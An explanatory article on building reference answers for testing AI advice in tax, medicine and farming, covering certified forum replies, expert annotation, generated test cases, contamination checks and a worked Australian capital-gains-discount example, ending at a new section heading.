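# Building reference answers for testing AI advice in expert fields: certified answers, expert annotation and generated cases

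## What reference answers are and why expert fields have so few

A reference answer is the answer that evaluators compare with the advice of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A collection of reference answers is usually called "ground truth", although the people and programs that supply the answers make mistakes. Without one, evaluators cannot tell correct advice from advice that merely reads well. This matters because people now routinely ask chatbots about tax, health, farming and public services. In 2026, Information Age reported a warning from the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) that a chatbot's tax answer might be based on another country's law or on outdated sources.

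*Building evals* (Albert, 2024), a guide for developers, lists four parts of a test: a question, the model's output, a "golden answer" (the reference answer) and a score. The tested model produces the output, and the grader compares it with the reference answer to produce the score. The grader can be a few lines of code, a person or a second language model, which is called an automatic grader or, in the research literature, an "LLM-as-a-judge". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a later guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the trade-offs between them. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it fails correct answers written in an unexpected form. A language model can grade free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run and someone has to calibrate it against human graders. People give the best verdicts, but they are slow and expensive.

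### Sums and advice

Some reference answers are easy to get. For example, a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income in 2024 owes $2,792 in US federal income tax before credits. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) had models calculate whole tax returns from complete facts about each taxpayer, and used code to compare the important lines with the output of a conventional tax program. One model calculated the tax in this example as $2,789 because it multiplied the income through the tax brackets, whereas the official instructions require anyone with less than $100,000 of taxable income to look the amount up in a table. The code could mark the line wrong without any human judgment.

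Even answers of this kind are scarce. The US tax authority publishes no answer key, so tax analysts built the 51 cases by hand. *CAPE* (2025), a paper on checking model outputs, cites an analysis in which, even among mathematical problems, only 60.3% had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify.

Reference answers are even harder to write for advice questions, which often have no single answer until someone fills in what the question leaves out. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example from Indian investing, the question of what returns a particular mutual fund has made. It lists five defensible readings of the question with five correct figures, from 13.66% to 15.67% a year. The right one depends on which version of the fund the investor holds, whether they invested all at once or monthly, and the period in question.

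One of their tax cases shows how the correct answer can depend on personal facts and dates. An Indian resident put Rs. 500,000 into an equity fund in June 2023, has already realized Rs. 60,000 of gains on shares this tax year, and now sells the fund. The tax is Rs. 26,145. An adviser whose arithmetic is correct will still get Rs. 18,345 if they forget that a single exemption covers both gains, or Rs. 23,516 if they apply the rule that India replaced in July 2024.

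In medicine, the right answer can also depend on the country. HealthBench is a set of health conversations from OpenAI for which physicians wrote down what a good reply should contain. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench cases to Japan, changing emergency numbers, drugs, insurance arrangements and clinical guidelines. They graded 18 models against both the adapted version and a plain machine translation. On the criteria that the adaptation had changed, the two versions gave different verdicts 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the grading. The ranking of the models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.817, where 1 means an identical order). An answer key from the wrong country can therefore produce a believable ranking even though it penalises sound advice.

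Reference answers are also scarce because experts' judgements differ. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online medical consultations, grades replies against a rubric, a list of points that an answer must, may or must not contain, rather than one model answer, because several different replies may be clinically appropriate. Such criteria help, but experts can still disagree about whether a reply meets them. Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. When pairs of physicians working for Hisada and colleagues judged whether a reply met a given criterion, they agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements before anyone reconciled them.

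For these reasons, a usable test item needs a question, a reference answer, grading criteria, a source, a date and a jurisdiction. Without the date, the Rs. 23,516 answer would look correct. Sometimes the reference answer also has to be conditional. When the question leaves a decisive fact open, Yadav and colleagues want the reply to state the basis it used and name the alternatives, and to ask the user only if it has no basis to go on.

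### What experts' time costs

Expert answers are scarce mostly because experts are busy. Microsoft's *Efficient Ground Truth Generation for Search Evaluation* (2025), an engineering write-up, describes a fairly modest project. The team was building a search system over a customer's technical documents and needed to know which pages were relevant to which queries. The people who could judge this worked on the production floor and had little time to spare. With 50 queries and 1,839 documents, indexed page by page, a full check would have required 91,950 page reviews. At a minute each, that is over 1,500 hours, most of a working year, and it would have produced only relevance judgements, with no written advice.

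The team used software to discard most of the pages before experts saw them. It pooled the top 100 results from each of three search methods, had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each page from 0 to 5, and sent experts only the pages that scored 4 or 5. For the 23 queries in the published results, this reduced 42,297 possible judgements to 246. In a calibration sample, the threshold caught about 90% of the pages that experts had called relevant. The other tenth would never reach an expert. That trade-off seems reasonable for a factory search engine, but it is harder to accept when the system being tested is itself a language model.

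Answers and grading criteria take longer to produce than relevance labels. HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that names cost as the basic limit of expert-written criteria. An oncologist's time can cost $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of automatic graders. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) observes that test sets labelled entirely by physicians tend to be small, because physician hours can't be expanded as needed the way GPU hours can.

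The most direct price comparison comes from Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing criteria for AI-drafted clinical notes. Each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes on average, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. A language model wrote rubrics for the same cases at about two cents each, a price gap of more than a thousand to one that would matter to any project manager. In the first four of seven rounds, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's on how to rank notes clearly less than two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. In the last three, the two levels of agreement were about the same. However, the company that sells the note-writing system paid for the work, and by the later rounds most notes scored so well that clinicians agreed less with one another, which gave the model's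 rubrics a lower level of agreement to match. Two rubrics can also rank notes alike while measuring different things.

Some reference answers also have to be updated, which adds to their cost. Tax thresholds and benefit rules change, so an answer that was right in June can be wrong in August. Albert treats writing questions and golden answers as typically a one-off cost, which is true for many tests but not for tests that depend on rules like these.

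### Three places to get them

The public has already paid for some of this work. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) runs a forum where taxpayers answer each other's questions, and its moderators certify some of the replies. The ATO says a certified reply must be technically correct, clear and concise, and link to further information. In general, a certified answer is a reply that an official body or verified professional has marked or issued as correct, and a test set's certified set consists of the items whose reference answers come from such replies. Ordinary forum replies are too unreliable to use instead. *Community Forum*, an assessment of the ATO's forum by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency during the forum's beta stage, reports research finding that up to 20% of replies on tax forums outside government were wrong or inaccurate. The ATO's *Disclaimer* describes even certified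 posts as general information, with none of the standing of a formal ruling.

The tasks in *PhysicianBench* (2026) come from written consultations that board-certified specialists had already answered, so its 11 clinicians only had to check that each task was faithful to the specialist's reply.

Evaluators cannot commission more certified answers, but they can pay specialists to answer questions that officials have not. These answers make up the expert set. Evaluators can then choose which questions get answered, including awkward ones that a moderator might pass over. Specialists also make mistakes, so a careful project mixes in hidden check items, which are questions with known answers, to measure each expert's accuracy.

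The third option is to have a language model write new questions, new answers or both. That model is the generator and its output is the generated set. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, built one from the British government's website. They collected 2,781 pages and had Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write questions and answers from them while posing as citizens of different ages, incomes and levels of education. This produced 22,066 pairs across all 16 subject areas of the site, far more than a panel of civil servants would write. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, less than half of one per cent of the set.

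| | Certified set | Expert set | Generated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Highest, though often for general information only | High, but varies with the expert | Borrowed from the source page, if the generator read it correctly |
| Realism | Real questions | Real questions | Imitations of real questions |
| Coverage | Whatever officials chose to certify | Whatever the evaluators choose and can afford | Almost anything with a written source |
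| Cost of one more item | Low, until the supply runs out | Tens to hundreds of dollars | Cents |

The central problem in building such a test set is that only the generated set can grow at will, but its reference answers are the least independent of the models under test. Suppose a generator still applies the capital-gains rule that India replaced in July 2024 and writes Rs. 23,516 into the answer key. A tested model that learned the same outdated rule from its training data gets the point, while one that applies the current law loses it. An automatic grader from the same family may well miss the error.

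Circularity occurs when the same model, or related ones, help with more than one of writing, answering and grading a test, so that shared errors go unnoticed. It can also produce self-bias, where a model scores higher on a test it wrote or graded than on an independent one. Circularity is an ordinary risk. For example, the models that Majithia and colleagues tested included the Qwen family, which had also supplied their generator. Ye and colleagues found that at least 27% of the test labels in one model-assisted medical benchmark were probably wrong or impossible to compute. They propose treating every reference label as an estimate of what a conscientious physician would say, which is sensible for all three sets and nearly essential for the generated one.

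Certified answers avoid most of this because officials wrote or checked them. But they are on public websites, so a tested model's training data may include the questions or answers, which evaluators call contamination. The model can then score well by recall.

### An invented tax forum

Suppose a team collects 6,000 threads from a tax forum, and 400 of them yield usable certified items. The team draws 200 uncertified threads at random and pays experts to answer them. Another 3,000 threads contain usable questions but have no expert answer, and the remaining 2,400 can't be used for testing. The team then uses a language model to generate 2,000 more cases.

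This invented test set has 2,600 items with reference answers, and the generator wrote 77% of them. The 200 expert items are the smallest group, but they were chosen at random, so they should resemble the 3,000 unanswered threads. The 400 certified items may not, because moderators decide which replies to certify. At the pace of the clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues, tax experts would need 885 hours to answer the 3,000 unanswered threads. At the price of that study's model-written rubrics, criteria for all 2,000 generated cases would cost about $40.

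## Collecting certified answers from public forums and official sources

The cheapest reference answers in the invented tax test are the 400 that officials had already certified. How much certification guarantees depends on who gives it, and it usually guarantees less than the word suggests.

### What the mark guarantees

Moderators on ATO Community, the ATO's forum, check every certified reply. The forum also has a "Most helpful" mark, which is easy to confuse with certification. The person who asked the question can give this mark to any reply they found useful, and moderators sometimes use it just to close a thread. A team that collects threads with software has to distinguish the two marks, because the tax law in a "Most helpful" reply may never have been checked. Moderators also write and certify articles on recurring questions, which the team can use as a second source of reference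 answers.

Even a certified reply is not binding advice. According to the ATO's *How our advice and guidance protects you*, if the binding part of a ruling turns out to be wrong, a taxpayer who relied on it owes no extra tax, interest or penalties for the mistake. A taxpayer who relied on ordinary guidance from the ATO's website has to pay the missing tax, but generally no interest or penalties. ATO Community is not on the list of products that carry either protection.

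A private ruling from the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) is the strongest reference answer available in tax. The ATO has to apply the ruling even if it is wrong, so it is the right answer for the taxpayer who holds it. The ATO also publishes edited versions of private rulings. These don't protect other taxpayers, but they are good raw material for test items because they usually describe the original taxpayer's facts in detail.

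Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), ran a similar forum until June 2025. Its staff replied under names such as "HMRC Admin 25", so readers could see who had written a reply but not whether anyone had checked it. In its *Terms and conditions*, HMRC warned that information on the forum, including its own, might be incorrect, out of context or out of date. LITRG, a British group that helps people on low incomes with tax, reported in *Where will people go for help now that the HMRC customer forums have closed?* (2025) that it had seen HMRC apparently give incorrect information there. ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, mentioned feedback from members about the quality of the replies and how long they took in *HMRC to close online forums*.

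China's State Administration of Taxation has a message board where officials answer the public. *TaxPraBen* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 500 test items taken from it. ChatGPT filtered out irrelevant or redundant material, and people checked the rest. As with HMRC, these answers have authority because an official wrote them.

For farming and gardening in the United States, the obvious source is Ask Extension, through which state universities answer questions from the public. It began in 2006, and some 7,700 experts have answered 500,000 questions, by the count in Cooperative Extension's *Ask Extension*. Michigan State University Extension's *Where can you ask gardening questions?* lists trained volunteers among these experts, along with Extension employees and university staff. In Minnesota, a volunteer Master Gardener replies by email, and the answers apply only to that state,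 according to University of Minnesota Extension's *Contacts for yard and garden*. In *MIRAGE*, Dongre, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a test of agricultural advice, starting from 218,000 exchanges in the service's archive.

The best-known medical source is MedRedQA, a set of 51,000 question-answer pairs from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum whose moderators verify clinicians' credentials. Each item pairs a patient's question with the verified reply that got the most votes. Abrar, Sermet and Demir (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions*, used these replies as ground truth for five models. They cited the moderators' checks as justification, but conceded that a verified physician can still give a wrong answer. The best model, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the clinicians only 51.2% of the time on average, and problems with the dataset probably explain some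 of the shortfall. Some replies ask the patient for more details or a clearer photo, and the dataset leaves out photos for privacy reasons. Other replies depend on when they were written. A clinician asked during the pandemic whether to bring an elderly relative to hospital had Covid in mind, but the question may not mention it.

Votes are the weakest form of approval. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *AdvisorQA*, collected 10,350 requests for everyday advice from Reddit, with an average of 164.2 votes per thread, and ranked the replies by votes. They treat votes as a measure of how helpful readers find a reply, which makes sense for everyday questions such as how to find out a girlfriend's ring size. It would make much less sense for tax, where readers might vote for a clever way to hide a capital gain. Some of the training threads come from a sister forum that permits only unethical tips,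 and people vote for the useful ones there too.

| Grade of authority | Example | What stands behind the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding ruling | ATO public and private rulings | The ATO must apply it, even if it is wrong | A private ruling protects only the taxpayer who holds it |
| Certified reply | Certified posts on ATO Community | A moderator checked the content | General information with no legal force |
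| Reply from an official account | "HMRC Admin" posts | An official wrote it | Perhaps nobody else checked it |
| Reply from a verified professional | r/AskDocs | Someone checked the writer's credentials | Good credentials don't prevent mistakes |
| Accepted or upvoted reply | "Most helpful" posts, r/LifeProTips | Readers liked it | Readers may not know the right answer |

Ask Extension falls around the fourth row, depending on whether a university specialist or a volunteer replied. The order of the third and fourth rows is debatable, because a tax lawyer who replies under their own name may well know more than the official looking after the forum that day.

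### The capital gains reply

One incident on ATO Community shows that a reply from an official account can be far from a certified answer. In November 2022 an Australian resident asked about the tax on selling an investment property they had bought while a non-resident. Australia normally lets individuals exclude half of a capital gain from their taxable income if they have owned the asset for at least a year. But section 115-105 of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1997 limits this discount to periods when the seller was a resident.

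Chen reported in *Taxpayers using ATO Community at risk of ‘plainly wrong’ advice*, an article for the trade publication Accountants Daily, that the top reply came from a verified ATO account. The reply told the asker that because they were selling as a resident, they could use the rules for residents and apply the discount after twelve months of ownership, and that they didn't have to use the version for foreign residents.

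The error could be expensive. Suppose the owner had made a $200,000 gain over ten years and had spent the first six abroad. Under the residency rule, they would get roughly four-tenths of the usual discount, so about $160,000 of the gain would be taxable. Someone who followed the reply would declare $100,000.

Matthew McKee, a Sydney tax lawyer, heard about the thread from a client who was a tax agent, and called the reply "plainly wrong" on a basic point. McKee was less concerned about the mistake than about the lack of any system to stop it from being published. McKee warned that a reader who relied on the reply could face penalties, because statements outside the private ruling system do not bind the ATO. The thread was also easy to find, as it came sixth when McKee searched Google for the discount and foreign residents.

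Chen describes the reply as coming from a verified account, but does not report that it carried the certified mark. The case is therefore good evidence that official accounts make basic errors, but it does not directly show that moderators certify wrong answers. When building a test, it is better to select replies by the mark than by the author. A team that took every reply from a verified ATO account would have included this error in its answer key and marked down models that answered correctly.

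Some certified replies may still be wrong. The hypothetical team could have experts check 100 of its 400 certified items, chosen at random. If ten of the 400 were wrong, the check would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of missing them all. Finding no errors would suggest that at most about ten are wrong, which most evaluators could accept.

### Which questions get certified

Moderators don't certify replies at random, so a set of certified answers can mislead even if every answer is accurate. On ATO Community, moderators let other members answer first and step in if nobody does. According to the ATO's *About* page, complex questions in particular may get no response from members. The moderators then ask specialists inside the ATO for help, which can take time.

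The ATO's criteria narrow the selection further. A reply has to be clear and concise, so a question that needs two pages of conditions to answer is a poor candidate. The reply also has to link to further information, which is hard if no official guidance covers the point. The certified articles exist because many people had asked similar questions. As a result, the certified set probably leans towards common questions with short, settled answers.

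HMRC's staff were blunter about what they would not answer. HMRC's *Customer Forums* were for general queries only, and staff would not tailor advice to individual circumstances or interpret the official guidance. When one user asked about expense rates for employees travelling outside the UK, HMRC replied that this was a matter for legislation and that it could not answer on the forum. When another asked about job-related accommodation and capital gains tax on the sale of a rental property, HMRC declined to comment on personal situations, "hypothetical or not". HMRC treated a question about tax relief on loans to family investment companies as tax planning, and suggested an accountant or, in cases of real uncertainty, its clearance service. Chatbots will usually give advice on questions like these, which are the ones where people need it most.

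Medical forums have a similar gap. Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, started with about 1.8 million posts from r/AskDocs and finished with 2,437 conversations. A large drop was inevitable because they wanted threads with at least two follow-up questions. Before the last step, they had 9,741 threads containing 37,191 questions, and physicians had answered only 58.1% of those questions. They then kept only fully answered threads, which cut the share with five or more turns from 17.7% to 7.6%, partly because a longer thread has more chances to contain an unanswered question. Losing long conversations matters because models did worse as conversations went on. By the third turn, their rate of wrong answers had roughly tripled.

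Forum questions also contain less detail than the ones people ask a chatbot in private, where they may type in their whole salary history. The ATO forbids users to post details that could identify them, and HMRC strongly recommended that users not discuss their financial affairs in detail.

Suppose a model gives correct advice on 90% of the invented team's 400 certified items but on only 70% of the other 3,200 usable threads. Its true score across all 3,600 is about 72%, so the certified set alone would overstate its accuracy by 18 points. Collecting more certified items wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would come through the same filter. The bias could also run the other way, since some replies were certified only because moderators found the question hard enough to take to a specialist. To measure the direction and size of the bias, the team needs the experts' answers to the 200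 randomly drawn threads.

Those 200 threads will still reflect who uses the forum. HMRC's forum at one point listed roughly 13,300 threads. Nearly half were in two sections, Self Assessment and personal tax, while the section on the minimum wage had 30.

### Contamination

Certified threads are public, so a tested model may have seen them in training. It is desirable for a model to learn tax law from the ATO's website, but a model that remembers a thread can score well on it and still give wrong advice to a taxpayer whose facts are slightly different.

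The simplest check is to compare a model's scores on threads from before and after its training cutoff, the point at which its main training data stops. A sharp fall after the cutoff suggests that the model was reproducing earlier answers from its training data. It might also mean that the law has since changed and the model's answers are out of date, which is a real failing but a different one. The fall must also be large enough to stand out from chance, which would take about 15 points if only 40 of the invented team's 400 certified items came after the cutoff and the model scored around 70%. The comparison is impossible when every thread predates the cutoff. The MedRedQA threads used in *MedRedFlag*, a set of 1,103 patient questions that rest on false assumptions, end in April 2022, before the cutoff of any current model.

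To test whether models are reciting answers from memory, researchers can reword existing questions instead of writing new ones. Gogani-Khiabani, Trivedi and Chyi (2025) tried this in *Performance of LLMs on VITA test*, using 130 questions from the exam that the US tax authority sets for volunteer tax preparers. The authority publishes the questions without answers, so an accountant and a certified tax preparer each answered all 130 and then met for three hours, after which they still disagreed on two. The team then wrote two new versions of every question, changing names, genders and phrasing but no amounts of money. Models that were reciting from memory should have scored lower on the new versions. GPT-4's accuracy instead rose from 65.6% to 90.6% on basic true/false questions, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 67.0% to 60.0% on basic multiple-choice questions. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues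 suggest that the models may generally have been reasoning, but they don't settle what caused the changes in accuracy. The test looks inconclusive, because the true/false group had only 32 original questions and a model that remembers the substance of an answer can still give it when the names change.

Changing the facts is a stronger safeguard against memorised answers. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, used SARA, a public set of tax cases that comes with a computer program for calculating the answers. They altered the amounts in some cases by up to 30%, altered numbers in the tax rules in others, and ran the program again to get new reference answers. A model that repeats the old answer is then usually wrong. They conclude that contamination partly inflates language models' scores, and that the models are unstable when cases and rules change. Forum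 advice comes with no such program, so an expert would have to rework each altered item by hand. Altering the rules also changes what the test measures, because it then tests whether a model can apply a rule it has been given and does little to test whether the model knows the law in force.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also tested for memory directly, with a quiz. They showed a model four versions of a SARA item, one of them the original, and asked which came from the dataset. "None of the above" was a fifth option. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers first ran the quiz without the original to find the positions that each model avoided, and then put the original there. They measured contamination as

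κ = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where p₀ is how often the model picks that position when the original is absent, and p₁ is how often it picks it when the original is there. For example, a model that goes from 10% to 55% scores 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, and one with no memory of the dataset should score about zero. However, another language model wrote the rewordings, so a tested model might pick out the original simply because it reads differently. Recognising a question doesn't prove that the model remembers the answer, either. And a model could have learned the answer from a paraphrase on some other website, without ever seeing the wording in the quiz.

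The most convincing test uses questions that have never been online, such as queries to a telephone helpline or a tax clinic. Experts have to answer them, which is expensive. People who phone a clinic also differ from people who post on a forum, so a lower score might only mean that the questions are harder. And the questions stay private only if everyone who handles them is careful, including the companies whose models receive them during testing.

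None of these methods covers a model that can search the web while being tested. McKee found the faulty capital gains thread with one ordinary search, and a chatbot with a search tool could find a certified thread just as easily. Evaluators should block the forum during the test, then read the search logs to check whether the model found a copy on another site.

### Replies that a chatbot may have drafted

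Newer threads carry less risk of contamination, but a chatbot may have written the replies. HMRC made contributors promise that their posts were not machine-generated, though such a promise is hard to enforce. The ATO's house rules have no such clause.

LITRG gives an example of what might get through. Its staff asked ChatGPT how someone who had just started a delivery job should pay tax, and got a clear, friendly guide that included a National Insurance rate of £3.70 a week, which has never existed. A moderator would probably notice an invented rate before certifying the reply, but an omission is easier to miss when the rest reads well. If the missing exception is one that tested models also tend to omit, they will get credit for omitting it. This makes the scoring circular in the part of the test set that was supposed to avoid that problem.

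No date range avoids both problems. Replies from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are almost certainly human work, but they are also the most likely to be in training data and to be out of date. The invented team can at least record the date of every reply and compare scores for replies from before and after the release.

### Permission and privacy

Being able to read a public forum doesn't give someone the right to republish it. HMRC's *Terms and conditions* allowed HMRC and the government to reuse posts but did not mention outside researchers, who should therefore ask permission first. Medical posts need more care. Anyone who downloads *MedRedFlag* has to confirm that their institution has given ethics approval, as the creator of the original dataset requires. Abrar and colleagues paraphrased patients' posts before printing any examples, and Munnangi and Savage discarded conversations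 in which the patient had deleted their account or posts partway through.

If a forum's terms allow it, a team should also keep a dated copy of each thread. HMRC took its forum offline after 30 June 2025, including the old threads. Anyone who had saved only the links could no longer show where their reference answers came from.

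## Turning a forum thread into a test item

A saved thread needs work before it can be used as a test item. The asker may have edited the question after the reply arrived, or left out the fact that decides the answer, and the reply may be little more than a link. For each of its 400 certified threads, the invented team removes personal data, keeps the version of the question that the expert answered, lists the missing facts, adds a date and a jurisdiction, splits the reply into separate facts, and writes the grading criteria. The capital gains question that an official account answered wrongly is a good worked example because so much in it depends on dates.

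### Cleaning up the question

Gauba, Pi and colleagues (2025) built *AgMMU*, a test of plant and pest knowledge, from 116,231 conversations between the public and agricultural experts. They used software to erase names, genders and addresses, and had people check the result. They added the month, the location and relevant background from the asker's post to each question to make it fair to the models.

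How much identifying detail evaluators can remove from a question depends on the field. A medical question often makes no sense without the patient's age and sex. In tax, a detail that could identify someone, such as the day they moved to Australia, may also determine the answer. Evaluators can shift all the dates in a question by the same number of days, which keeps the intervals between them the same, but they must check that no date has crossed a change in the law or moved into another tax year.

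Next, the evaluators have to establish which version of the question the expert answered, because people edit their posts. The dataset behind *MedRedFlag* has no timestamps, so the researchers dropped every question that showed signs of editing. They also dropped posts that referred to images, and pairs in which the question or the reply had fewer than ten words. These filters removed about a third of the pairs, leaving 33,090. Later they excluded cases in which the clinician had relied on something the patient added in a comment.

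If a team has saved the whole thread, the question should include details the asker added in comments, such as a date, but only those posted before the expert replied. In *CGT Discount for Foreign Resident* (2024), a thread on ATO Community, one reply mentions applying the 50% discount "if applicable". The asker brings up a pro-rated discount and asks for an official response only after that reply. Pairing the follow-up with the earlier reply would produce a reference answer that misses the point of the question.

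### Finding the missing facts

The reworded capital gains question, invented for this example, might read: "I bought a flat in Brisbane as an investment while I was living overseas. I've since moved to Australia and I'm a resident now. If I sell, do I get the 50% capital gains discount?"

A useful way to look for gaps is to list the facts the expert already knows and the facts still missing, as Dongre and colleagues do for each item in the part of MIRAGE that comes from longer conversations. A missing fact is worth asking about only if the asker's goal depends on it.

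The asker doesn't say when they bought the flat, when they plan to sell it or when they became a resident. They may also be using "resident" loosely. The ATO's *Know your tax residency status* distinguishes Australian, foreign and temporary residents for tax purposes, and these categories don't follow the immigration rules, so the asker's visa alone doesn't determine their tax residency. It would also help to know whether they own the flat personally or through a company or trust, and whether they ever lived in it, since a separate exemption covers a person's main home.

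### Confirming the rule

The ATO's *CGT discount worksheet* sets out the calculation. For an asset that an individual bought after 8 May 2012, and has owned for at least a year, the formula is:

discount = days as an Australian resident ÷ (2 × days owned)

The 2 is there because the full discount is 50%. Someone who was a resident throughout gets all of it, and someone who was never a resident gets nothing. Days as a temporary resident don't count.

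An evaluator who read only the ATO's web page *CGT discount for foreign residents* (2025) could get this item wrong. The page describes the apportioned discount for people who were Australian residents earlier but foreign residents when they sold. Its example is Eliza, who bought a rental property in 2013, left for the United Kingdom in 2016 and sold in 2017. The asker with the Brisbane flat sold as an Australian resident after a period as a foreign resident. A reader might conclude that such a seller gets the full discount, which is the mistake the official account made in its reply.

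Treasury's draft explanatory material for the law, *Removing Capital Gains Tax Discount for Foreign Individuals* (2019), removes the doubt. The formula applies to anyone who was a foreign or temporary resident for any part of the time they owned the asset. In one example, a foreign resident becomes an Australian resident halfway through a two-year holding period and gets a 25% discount. The ATO's page refers readers to section 115-115 of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1997 for the formulas, so the item should cite that section and the worksheet.

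The evaluators can now fill in the missing facts. Suppose the asker bought the flat on 4 April 2017, became an Australian tax resident on 9 March 2022, sold on 20 June 2025 and made a gain of $200,000. They owned the flat for 3,000 days and were a resident for 1,200 of them. The discount is 1,200 ÷ (2 × 3,000) = 20%, or $40,000. If the asker has no capital losses, $160,000 of the gain is taxable.

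The item should accept "about 20%", because even official documents count days differently. The ATO worksheet counts both the first and the last day. Treasury calculated its 25% as 365 ÷ 1,460, but the worksheet's method gives 366 ÷ 1,462, or 25.03%, for the same dates. The worksheet also has an error in step 30, which for some older assets multiplies the figure from step 27, a ratio, when it must mean the capital gain from step 29. This doesn't affect the Brisbane flat, but it is a reason to work through an official source instead of copying it.

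### Adding a date and a jurisdiction

Australia has since changed its law on capital gains. On 29 May 2026, the ATO's *Tax reform* (2026) described a plan to replace the 50% discount with cost base indexation, which raises the purchase price in line with inflation before the gain is calculated. The ATO said the measure was not yet law. Holding Redlich's *Update on status of key tax measures announced in Budget 2026-27* (2026) confirms that it became law four weeks later, though the new rules start only on 1 July 2027. An evaluator relying on a copy of the ATO's page saved in May would have an outdated source, even though it came from an official website.

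The sale in June 2025 falls under the old rules, so the 20% stands. If the asker sold in August 2027 instead, the answer would be less certain. Tax practitioners who studied the new law concluded that people who have been both Australian and foreign residents since May 2012 will generally keep the pro-rated discount, according to Accounting Times' *Unexpected CGT discount for partial residents uncovered in new analysis* (2026). But Treasury has said it intends to look further at how the changes apply to such people. A model that has learned only the headline change might tell this asker that indexation applies. That would probably be wrong, but an answer key needs more certainty, so the team should leave the 2027 version out until Treasury decides.

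Each item therefore needs the date of the events in the question, the date someone last checked the law, and a date for the next check. For the Brisbane flat, the next check should come no later than 1 July 2027. Accountants Daily's *Top 10 things you need to know about the CGT changes* (2026) reports that Treasury published a second set of draft changes on 4 August 2026 and gave the public until 21 August to comment, which is a reason to check sooner.

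### Splitting the reply into facts

Some certified replies contain very little to split. In January 2024 an ATO Community member who had bought a property in 2003 and moved abroad in 2007 asked whether they would still get the 50% discount on the gain up to May 2012. The certified reply contains links to the ATO's explanation and the worksheet, and a warning that the discount is "not as simple as 50% between 2003 and 2012".

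That is sensible advice but a poor reference answer, because the substance is in the linked pages. A grader who had only this reply could not tell whether a model had worked out the discount correctly, so someone has to follow the links and complete the answer. If the owner was never an Australian resident after 8 May 2012, the day-counting method gives no discount. If they instead have the property valued as at that date, they get the 50% discount on the gain that had built up by then. The ATO gives the example of Violet, who lives in France and made a gain of $1,000,000, of which $100,000 had built up by 8 May 2012. Her discount is $50,000, or 5% of the whole gain. So the member's guess was roughly right, provided they got the valuation.

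Once the substance of an answer is written down, evaluators split it into separate facts so that a grader can check each one. Software can do this, but it easily drops conditions. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on medical replies. One reply advised that if certain tests were rare or uncommon, the patient's doctors might suggest a specialist who knew those tests better. FActScore, a method designed for biographies, turned this into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and "they may recommend that you see a specialist". The reply did not make the first two claims, and the third omits the condition that the tests be rare or uncommon.

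Huang and colleagues hand-checked the claims that three methods extracted from three replies. They found that 14 of FActScore's 75 claims were valid, compared with 28 of 39 from their own method and 9 of 10 from VeriScore, which left out most of the content. The sample is small and they were judging their own method, but the types of error are still worth looking for. Repeated claims also matter, because a model can gain or lose the same point twice.

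Tax replies carry the same risk. If software drops "if applicable" from the reply in *CGT Discount for Foreign Resident*, the remaining claim is that the seller gets the 50% discount, which is false for many foreign residents. A person should therefore compare the list of facts with the reply before anyone writes criteria from the list.

### Writing the criteria

The Brisbane question yields two items. The open version leaves out the dates, as the asker did, and tests whether a model identifies them as relevant. The full version includes the dates and tests whether the model can apply the rule.

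| | Open version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | As the asker wrote it | Adds the dates, the $200,000 gain, that the asker owns the flat personally, has never lived in it and has no capital losses |
| Missing facts | Dates of purchase, sale and tax residence | None |
| Reference answer | Time as a foreign resident after 8 May 2012 reduces the discount. For a flat bought after that date, divide resident days by twice the days owned | The discount is 20%, so $160,000 is taxable |
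| Must | Explain that the discount depends on past residence, and either give the rule or ask for the dates | Give a discount of about 20% and a taxable gain of about $160,000 |
| May | Link to the worksheet, suggest a tax agent, mention the main home exemption | Show the day count, link to the worksheet, suggest a tax agent |
| Must not | Promise 50% because the asker is a resident now, or give one percentage as if the dates were known | Apply the full 50%, refuse any discount, or use the rules that start in July 2027 |
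| Source | Section 115-115 and the ATO worksheet | Section 115-115 and the ATO worksheet |
| Date and jurisdiction | Australia, for a sale before 1 July 2027 | Australia, for a sale on 20 June 2025 |

The open version needs a conditional answer because some people in this position get the full 50%. An owner who bought from abroad in 2009, moved to Australia in 2011 and stayed was already a resident when the rule changed, so the change doesn't affect them. A criterion that required the model to deny the full discount would be wrong.

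The "must not" row takes the most knowledge to write, because the writer has to foresee plausible mistakes. In this example, the official account's reply supplied one. In other threads, incorrect replies further down are a good source of them, so those replies are worth saving too.

### When the asker has the wrong idea

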